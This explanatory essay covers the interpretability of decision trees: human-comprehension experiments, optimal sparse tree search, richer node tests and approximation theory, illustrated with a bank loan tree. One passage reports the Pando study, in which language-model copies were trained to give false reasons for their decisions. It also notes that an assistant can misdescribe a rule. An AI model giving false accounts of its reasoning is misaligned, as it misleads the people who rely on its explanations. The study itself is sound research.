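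The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Slack and colleagues report that Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, each with 150 people, using sets of rules. More complex rules took people longer to use but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Perhaps people in Lage's experiments and Piltaver's study slowed down enough to avoid mistakes. People in Slack's study got 77% of the answers right, while Piltaver's respondents got nearly 98% right in the classify task. This may be partly because the people in Slack's study were given meaningless feature names and, in many cases, probably had no experience of reading trees.

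### Learning the rules of a tree

A person can look at a tree without learning what it contains. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) used decision trees to teach people to identify cases in which cancer was suspected and the patient needed further tests. More rules give a learner more knowledge but can cause cognitive overload, so the researchers looked for the most effective subset of rules to teach.

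The researchers found that how well people understood a tree correlated with its characteristics, and trained a machine-learning model to predict comprehension from those characteristics. They then used the model to choose trees for a second set of experiments, with data on Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. People's understanding and classification performance both improved significantly.

This approach replaces a general formula, such as c₁, with a prediction based on how people performed. That is sensible, because the best measure may depend on the subject. Slack and colleagues cite another experiment by Lage's group that used people's responses to choose among decision trees. The measure that the procedure optimised, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, differed between datasets.

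Teaching only selected rules can also leave most of a large tree untaught. If a bank's tree had a million leaves and a clerk could learn 50 rules, the clerk would know how the bank treats applicants at those 50 leaves but would need the tree for everyone else. If most applicants ended up at those 50 leaves, the clerk could be very good at the job without understanding the whole policy.

### When people prefer longer rules

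If shorter explanations were always better, people should prefer a short rule to a longer one that works equally well. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested this by pairing short rules with longer ones that covered a similar number of cases, mostly with similar accuracy. They asked people recruited online which rule in each pair was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the longer rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and a brown spore print.

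In the main experiment, 258 people gave 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if people tended to prefer longer rules. τ was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms and 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities, both statistically significant. For rules about traffic accidents and films, it was close to 0. People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four topics.

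Part of the reason may be that people misread "and". In "He invited friends and colleagues", a guest may be just one or the other. Someone who reads a rule this way may think that an extra condition makes it cover more cases rather than fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a second group an entry quiz with extra questions that required the logical meaning of "and". Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). The quiz failure rate was 31% with the extra questions and 11% without them for cities, and 44% and 13% for mushrooms.

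This is a problem for explaining decisions with paths, since a path of 20 tests written as a sentence contains 19 uses of "and". Fürnkranz and colleagues suspect that a drawn tree may be safer than a written rule because its branches show how the conditions combine, but they did not test this.

Readers' knowledge of the subject also affects which models they prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which students compared models for two datasets. The students found larger models more comprehensible for the dataset about labour, which the researchers expected them to know something about, and smaller models more comprehensible for the less familiar one about contact lenses. In an earlier study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a method that weighted every feature and separated the evidence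 for a diagnosis from the evidence against it.

These findings count against using length as the only measure of a good explanation, but they mostly concern what people find convincing. People can be convinced by a rule they can't use, or reject one they understand perfectly. This matters when an explanation includes needless tests from a path. For example, if an applicant with a guarantor and no past default gets a loan at any income, a letter that also mentions the low income might seem more thorough, and therefore more plausible, than the irreducible reason, even though it is less informative.

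### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can also understand an explanation correctly and then read too much into it. For *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers told 99 of them about decision trees that predict a person's risk of a chronic disease, and the other 101 about logistic regressions that do the same.

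Every participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changed with two of the features, and a sentence describing a change that would reverse the prediction. For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer for only one of the statements.

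When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of people were right with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, far fewer people noticed, and the highest share was 39%, with the sentence. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were also significantly more confident than people who saw that they could not tell. People given decision trees recognised the limits of their explanations less often than those given logistic regressions.

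The loan tree can lead to the same kind of mistake. Xuan and colleagues calculated a feature's importance in a decision tree from how much its tests reduce the Gini index in the training data, and scaled the results to add up to 1. For the loan tree's 100 applicants, this gives 5/14 for income, 5/14 for the guarantor and 4/14 for a past default. The tree refuses everyone with a past default. The numbers are correct, but an applicant with a past default who saw them might conclude that the default matters least and that a guarantor could make up for it.

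The applicant could discover the mistake by looking at a tree of four leaves, but might only ever see the summary of a tree with a million. The bank would therefore need to explain what the numbers do not mean, for example that a feature's overall importance does not show how it affected an applicant's own case.

### From 11 leaves to a million

The largest trees in Piltaver's survey had 11 leaves, and the deepest had 7 tests on its longest path. A tree of that depth can have from 8 leaves, if it is one-sided, to 128, if it is full, so the deepest trees in the survey were much closer to a list of rules than to a full tree. A full tree of depth 20 has about 95,000 times as many leaves as the largest tree the survey's participants read.

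Piltaver and colleagues do not consider the small range a drawback, because people rarely use large trees by hand, but they urge caution in applying their conclusions to large trees. This warning applies differently to a single path than to the whole tree.

The results can reasonably be extended to somewhat longer single paths. If the average classify question took three tests, and all the errors came from individual tests that were equally likely to go wrong, a 97.6% success rate over three tests would mean about 85% over 20. If the errors were slips unrelated to path length, such as choosing the wrong answer from the menu, the success rate would stay near 98%. Slack's finding that people make more mistakes on longer paths suggests that it would fall. Most experienced readers could probably still follow a path of 20 plainly worded tests, but a bank should not assume that every applicant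 will follow it correctly.

The results give much less evidence about how well people understand a whole tree of this size. The near-perfect correlation between leaves and ratings cannot continue for long as trees grow, because the scale stops at 5. None of the 11 trees had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", so the survey did not reach the point where most people give up. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Huysmans and colleagues proposed a threshold of complexity beyond which a model is of limited practical use, but an experiment with small models cannot show where that threshold is for trees.

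The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. In the discover task, people wrongly answered more than a quarter of the questions about trees with at most 11 leaves. There is no reason to expect them to do better with a much larger tree unless it has a pattern they can recognise. Reading a million leaves would take 61 days, which is a stronger argument than any extrapolation from these experiments because it does not depend on how quickly accuracy falls.

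### Language models as readers and assistants

A language model might be able to read a large tree on a person's behalf. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in which the tree is hidden. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, each according to its own decision tree. The trees were full, with a depth of 1 to 4, and the inputs had ten features. GPT-5.1, a larger model, then received ten of a copy's decisions and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 applied this rule to new cases.

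Without any other help, predictions for copies that had no training in explaining themselves were right 94.4% of the time at depth 1, 83.9% at depth 2, 64.5% at depth 3 and 57.2% at depth 4. Guessing would be right roughly 50% of the time. The best tool for examining a copy's internal calculations raised the depth 4 result to only 60.8%.

The main obstacle was probably a lack of information, so this sharp decline does not mean that language models cannot read trees of depth 4. The larger model never saw the tree, and ten decisions can reach at most ten of its 16 leaves. A simple program that searched for trees consistent with the ten decisions did hardly better, with 58.2%, even though it knew that the rule was a tree. For a bank's customers, the result is an argument for disclosing the tree itself, because a few published decisions reveal little about even a small one.

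*Pando* also shows how much an assistant's explanations can help or harm. Zhong and colleagues trained some copies to give the true reasons for their decisions and others to give false ones. The larger model's predictions were right in 81.8% of cases with the true reasons and 73.0% without them. False reasons reduced the figure from 75.0% to 73.1%.

An assistant's job is much easier if the bank discloses its tree, because the assistant can write a program to search a million leaves instead of reading them as text. Suppose a regulator asks whether anybody with an income under 20,000 and no guarantor can get a loan. The program follows every branch consistent with those two details and lists the leaves that grant a loan. It finds none in the loan tree, and the same search is quick even in a full tree of depth 20. The assistant turns the regulator's question into a search, then explains the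 result in plain words.

Either step can go wrong. The assistant might search for people with a past default when the regulator asked about people without one, or it might describe a rule with many exceptions as if it had none. The regulator can check an individual case by following its path, and an auditor can run a separate program to check a general claim. With a large neural network, the same kind of check may take far too long. But even a correct answer can lead the regulator to conclude more than it supports, as happened to many of the people in Xuan's study.

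Help of this kind makes the tree more explainable, because people can get reasons for more decisions and answers to questions about the whole policy that they could not have worked out by hand. But the assistant's ability to search the tree does not by itself make the tree interpretable to them. A regulator who has received a hundred correct answers about the policy may still be unable to predict the answer to the next question.

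The exception is a tree that computes a simple rule. An assistant examining the 20-bit parity tree might suggest that the answer is 1 whenever the number of 1s is odd. A program could confirm this for all 1,048,576 leaves, and the person would then understand everything the tree computes. As before, that understanding would come from the sentence stating the rule, not from the tree. A rule that agreed with the tree in only 97% of cases would be a useful approximation, but unless the assistant could also describe the other 3%, the rule would have the weakness that Rudin finds in explanation models.

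## Whether trees can be kept small without losing accuracy

If a tree with ten leaves is as accurate as one with a million, people can read the smaller tree instead. Whether a small tree is accurate enough depends on both the data and the algorithm, because the usual algorithms can grow a tree much larger than the task requires.

### How greedy growing adds leaves

Suppose a bank lends in euros and dollars, and grants a loan only if the applicant earns in the currency of the loan. Half of the applicants want each currency, and half of each group earn in euros. A tree can express this rule with three tests: one for the currency of the loan and, on each branch, one for the currency of the income. But neither feature alone helps predict the decision, since half of the applicants for each currency get a loan, and so do half of the earners in each currency.

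A greedy algorithm scores one test at a time, so it gives both currency tests a score of zero. If homeowners happen to be slightly more common among the approved applicants, the algorithm tests home ownership first. It then needs all three currency tests on each branch, so the tree has seven tests and eight leaves instead of three tests and four leaves. Pruning can't remove the useless home ownership test at the top, because it cuts from the bottom.

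Rudin writes that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, also point out that a greedy algorithm doesn't show how far its tree is from the best one. If the tree predicts badly, the developer can't tell whether a better tree of the same size exists.

### Searching for the best small tree

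Lin and colleagues' program, GOSDT, looks for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. CART's pruning formula has the same form. The difference is that CART compares only cut-back versions of a tree it has already grown, while GOSDT considers every tree that the available tests allow.

With a penalty of 0.01, each added leaf must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point, which means correcting at least 100 predictions in a set of 10,000 loan records. Leaves can also meet this requirement as a group. In the currency example, the first test alone corrects nothing, but all three tests together add three leaves and cut the error rate from 50% to zero.

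The penalty also limits the size of the whole tree. For a yes-or-no decision, a single leaf gets at most half of the cases wrong, so its total of error and penalty is at most 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. A tree with 52 leaves has a total of at least 0.52 even if it never makes a mistake, so the best tree at this penalty never has more than 51 leaves. A full tree of depth 20 could be the best only if the penalty were below about one two-millionth. The optimal tree therefore depends on the chosen penalty, and a developer still has to find out how much each penalty reduces accuracy.

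GOSDT rules out many trees at once, because checking each one would take far too long. Suppose it has already found the loan tree, which makes no errors on the 100 applicants and has a total of 0.04. Suppose also that four of the ten applicants with a past default have a guarantor. A tree that begins by granting a loan to everybody with a guarantor gets those four wrong and has at least two leaves, so its total is at least 0.06, whatever its other tests are. GOSDT can skip every such tree. It also recognises when different sequences of tests lead to the same group of applicants, and solves the problem for that group only once.

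Numerical features make the search harder. If 1,024 applicants all have different incomes, there are 1,023 places to put a threshold. Some programs shorten the search by skipping thresholds between neighbours with the same answer, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that the best programs could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT by first training an ensemble and using it to guess where good trees are likely to be. In an experiment on COMPAS data and FICO credit data, the ensemble had 40 trees with one split each. With its help, GOSDT generally reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial program for optimal trees. The ensemble only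 guides the search, so nobody has to understand it to read the final tree.

Rudin and colleagues illustrate the benefit of better search with a standard artificial dataset called Monk 2, in which the answer is yes when exactly two of six features have their first value. CART's tree had 16 leaves and was right in 69.4% of test cases, while GOSDT's had nine leaves and was right in 73.2%. Neither tree is good, since always answering no would be right for about 67% of all possible cases. A tree that followed the rule exactly would need 41 leaves. Optimisation can shrink a wasteful tree, but it can't make a counting rule compact in tree form. It also doesn't guarantee short reasons, since even optimal trees often have needless tests on their paths.

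### What small models cost in accuracy

Rudin argues that, after some preparation of the data, complex classifiers such as neural networks and random forests often perform no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Her claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of applicants' ages, incomes and debts. If opaque models were much more accurate, her objections to post-hoc explanation would matter less in practice.

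One of Rudin's examples is a model with three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses far more information. This is good evidence that COMPAS is needlessly complicated. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm. Rudin also reports that standard machine-learning methods were about as accurate as interpretable ones at predicting rearrest, which is a more relevant comparison.

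Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these led to larger improvements. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this advantage of interpretable models. The most accurate models the team found were sparse, meaning they had few parts.

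Rudin and colleagues argue that simple models do so well because many problems have a large number of different models with nearly the lowest possible error. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. This makes the claim plausible for many tables of data, but does not guarantee it for any particular one.

Rudin and colleagues also distinguish sparsity from interpretability. They see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accept that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. A developer can make a photograph classifier more interpretable without making it smaller. But a tree with plain tests is hard to understand mainly because of its size, so the relevant trade-off for such a tree is between accuracy and sparsity.

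They also do not think smaller models are always better for the reader. They write that "more sparsity does not always equate to more interpretability" and cite earlier work on people's resistance to overly simple accounts of complex matters. For loans, they suggest using a larger model to combine the results of several small ones. One small model might cover the length of an applicant's credit history, and another might cover past defaults. Extreme sparsity is still necessary where people have to memorise the model, as in some medical and criminal-justice settings.

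Rudin and colleagues do not make the same claim for images, sound or text. Neural networks have an advantage with such data, and small trees that test single pixels are not a serious alternative, because one pixel means almost nothing by itself. For these data, they propose neural networks whose intermediate steps people can follow, for example networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of known ones.

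*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison, gives a mixed picture even for tables. It tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 79 for yes-or-no classification and 137 for predicting a number. Ordinary trees were limited to a depth of 6 because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. GOSDT had a maximum depth between 2 and 6 and a penalty per leaf between 0.01 and 0.2. With a penalty of 0.2, the best tree for a yes-or-no question can have at most three leaves.

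In classification, most of the methods performed so similarly that no stable ranking emerged. Ordinary trees performed slightly better than GOSDT, whose trees were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to train. The explainable boosting machine performed best, by a small margin. It learns a separate curve for each feature, sometimes adds effects for pairs of features, and sums the results.

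Trees did worse at predicting numbers. They ranked in the lowest group, behind explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Their rank fell further when the test cases had outcomes in a range missing from the training data. A bank predicting how much of a loan it will recover might therefore do better with another kind of readable model than with a deeper tree.

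The benchmark shows that small trees are competitive in accuracy with other readable classifiers, and that an optimal search can make them even smaller with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't measure how much accuracy trees lose by being kept small, because Billa and colleagues included neither deeper trees nor opaque models such as random forests.

### Fewer but richer tests

Another way to shrink a tree is to let each test combine several conditions. Suppose a bank asks applicants under 25 or over 70 for a guarantor and lends to everyone else. An ordinary tree tests whether the applicant is under 25, then whether they are over 70, and repeats the guarantor test on two branches, which makes four tests and five leaves. If a single test could check for "under 25 or over 70", the tree would need two tests and three leaves.

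*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* calls trees with such tests shape generalized trees. Each node uses one feature and a "shape function" that assigns every value of that feature to a branch. To learn the function, the algorithm grows a small ordinary tree on that feature alone to divide its values into ranges, then assigns the ranges to branches to separate the classes as well as possible. It does this for every feature and keeps the best result. A reader can see the whole test as a strip of values in two colours.

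The paper compared shape generalized trees with CART on 26 datasets, at maximum depths from 2 to 6. With the best depth for each dataset, average test accuracy was 85.2% for CART, 86.3% for shape generalized trees and 87.8% for a version with up to three branches at each test. But a tree of depth 6 can have 729 leaves with three branches at each test, compared with 64 with two, so some of the extra accuracy may come from size. The whole model may also take much more reading to understand, though each path still has at most six tests.

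These trees are grown greedily, one test at a time. The same researchers have since published a method that searches for the best tree (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026, in *Literati*). It penalises a tree for each test and each change-point, a value at which a test switches from one branch to the other. "Under 25" has one change-point, and "under 25 or over 70" has two. In their main experiment, they allowed at most three change-points per test.

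Counting change-points helps show whether the difficulty has only moved into the nodes. The ordinary tree for the age rule has four tests with one change-point each. The richer tree has two tests with three change-points in total, counting one for the guarantor test. Most of the difficulty has moved into the nodes, but some has disappeared because the guarantor test appears once instead of twice.

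In other cases, a smaller tree only moves the complexity into its tests. If a bank lists 1,024 past applicants by income and approvals alternate with refusals, an ordinary tree that tests only income needs 1,023 tests to classify them all. A shape generalized tree could do it with one test, but that test would have 1,023 change-points and be no easier to read. Limiting each test to three change-points rules this out, although a tree of depth 6 can still have up to 63 tests and 189 change-points.

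Upadhya and Cohen's results also separate the benefit of richer tests from the benefit of a better search. The table gives average training accuracy for 24 datasets.

| Maximum depth | CART | *Literati*, ordinary tests | *Literati*, up to three change-points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 79.6% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 82.7% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 87.6% | 92.3% | 92.7% |

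Most of the gain comes from the search, which adds four percentage points to CART's accuracy at depth 3. Richer tests add only about half a point more. With ordinary tests, *Literati*'s trees of depth 4, which have at most 16 leaves, fit the training data almost as well as CART's trees of depth 6, which can have 64. This is much broader evidence than Monk 2 that growing trees greedily uses more leaves than necessary.

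Accuracy on new cases matters more, and there the differences are smaller. *Literati* averaged 90.6%, compared with 87.6% for CART. The best greedy shape generalized trees, which a second procedure had refined, reached 89.6%, but so did one of the search methods that use only ordinary tests. Richer tests seem to add about one percentage point to what a good search achieves with ordinary ones.

The trees described as "optimal" may also not be the best possible. *Literati* considers only a limited set of thresholds, and it often runs out of time before it can prove that its tree is the best even among those. With up to three change-points and a one-hour limit, it completed the proof in every run at depth 3 but in only 24% of runs at depth 6.

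*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* acknowledges that its tests can take more effort to understand than ordinary ones, and that researchers have yet to study how well people read them. Replacing a repeated branch with a single test that has two change-points is probably worthwhile. It is an open question whether 20 such tests are easier to understand than 40 ordinary ones.

### When a small tree can approximate a complex model

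Experiments can show that a small tree works on particular datasets. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask more generally how deep a tree built from a given set of simple tests must be to closely imitate a complicated yes-or-no function, such as a neural network. They measure accuracy by how often the tree and the function agree on cases drawn from some population.

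They prove that exactly one of the following is true for any function and any set of tests that is simple in a technical sense (it has a finite "VC dimension", as thresholds on single features do):

- For some populations, no tree of any size comes arbitrarily close to the function.
- Some tree comes as close as one likes for every population, but no limit on its depth follows from the desired accuracy alone.
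- A single fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

A tree that tests only income cannot imitate the rule "income is greater than debts", because two people with the same income may have different debts. If the tree can also compare debts with fixed amounts, it can approximate the boundary with a staircase. But if income and debts can be arbitrarily close, most people in a population may be near the boundary. The closer they are to it, the more steps the tree needs, so no fixed depth is enough for all such populations.

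Now suppose both amounts are under 100,000 and always differ by at least 10,000. The staircase can have wide steps. The tree finds which of five 20,000-wide bands the income is in, then compares the debts with the middle of that band. With ten leaves and a depth of 4, it classifies everyone correctly. The same method needs 100 leaves if the smallest difference is 1,000, and 1,000 leaves if the smallest difference is 100. A small tree is possible here because no cases fall close to the boundary.

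Bressan and colleagues prove that if a formula for adding depth as accuracy improves, such as one more test each time the error halves, works for all populations, then a fixed depth works too. This is surprising because one might expect some functions to need a little more depth for each improvement in accuracy.

The proof depends on whether shallow trees can do slightly better than guessing. Suppose that, for every population, some tree of depth 3 agrees with the function at least 51% of the time. Then a fixed number of such trees can imitate the function by majority vote, and one can stack them into a single tree, as with a random forest. If the vote took 101 trees, the merged tree would have a depth of up to 303, which is fixed but could make the tree far too large to read.

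The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a readable tree, even though the paper's title uses the word "interpretable". Bressan and colleagues prove that a suitable tree exists but don't address how to find it. They also measure complexity mainly by depth, and the fixed depth may be large. Any rule about 20 yes-or-no features has a tree of depth 20 or less, since a tree can test them all. For one such rule, the parity of 20 bits, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves.
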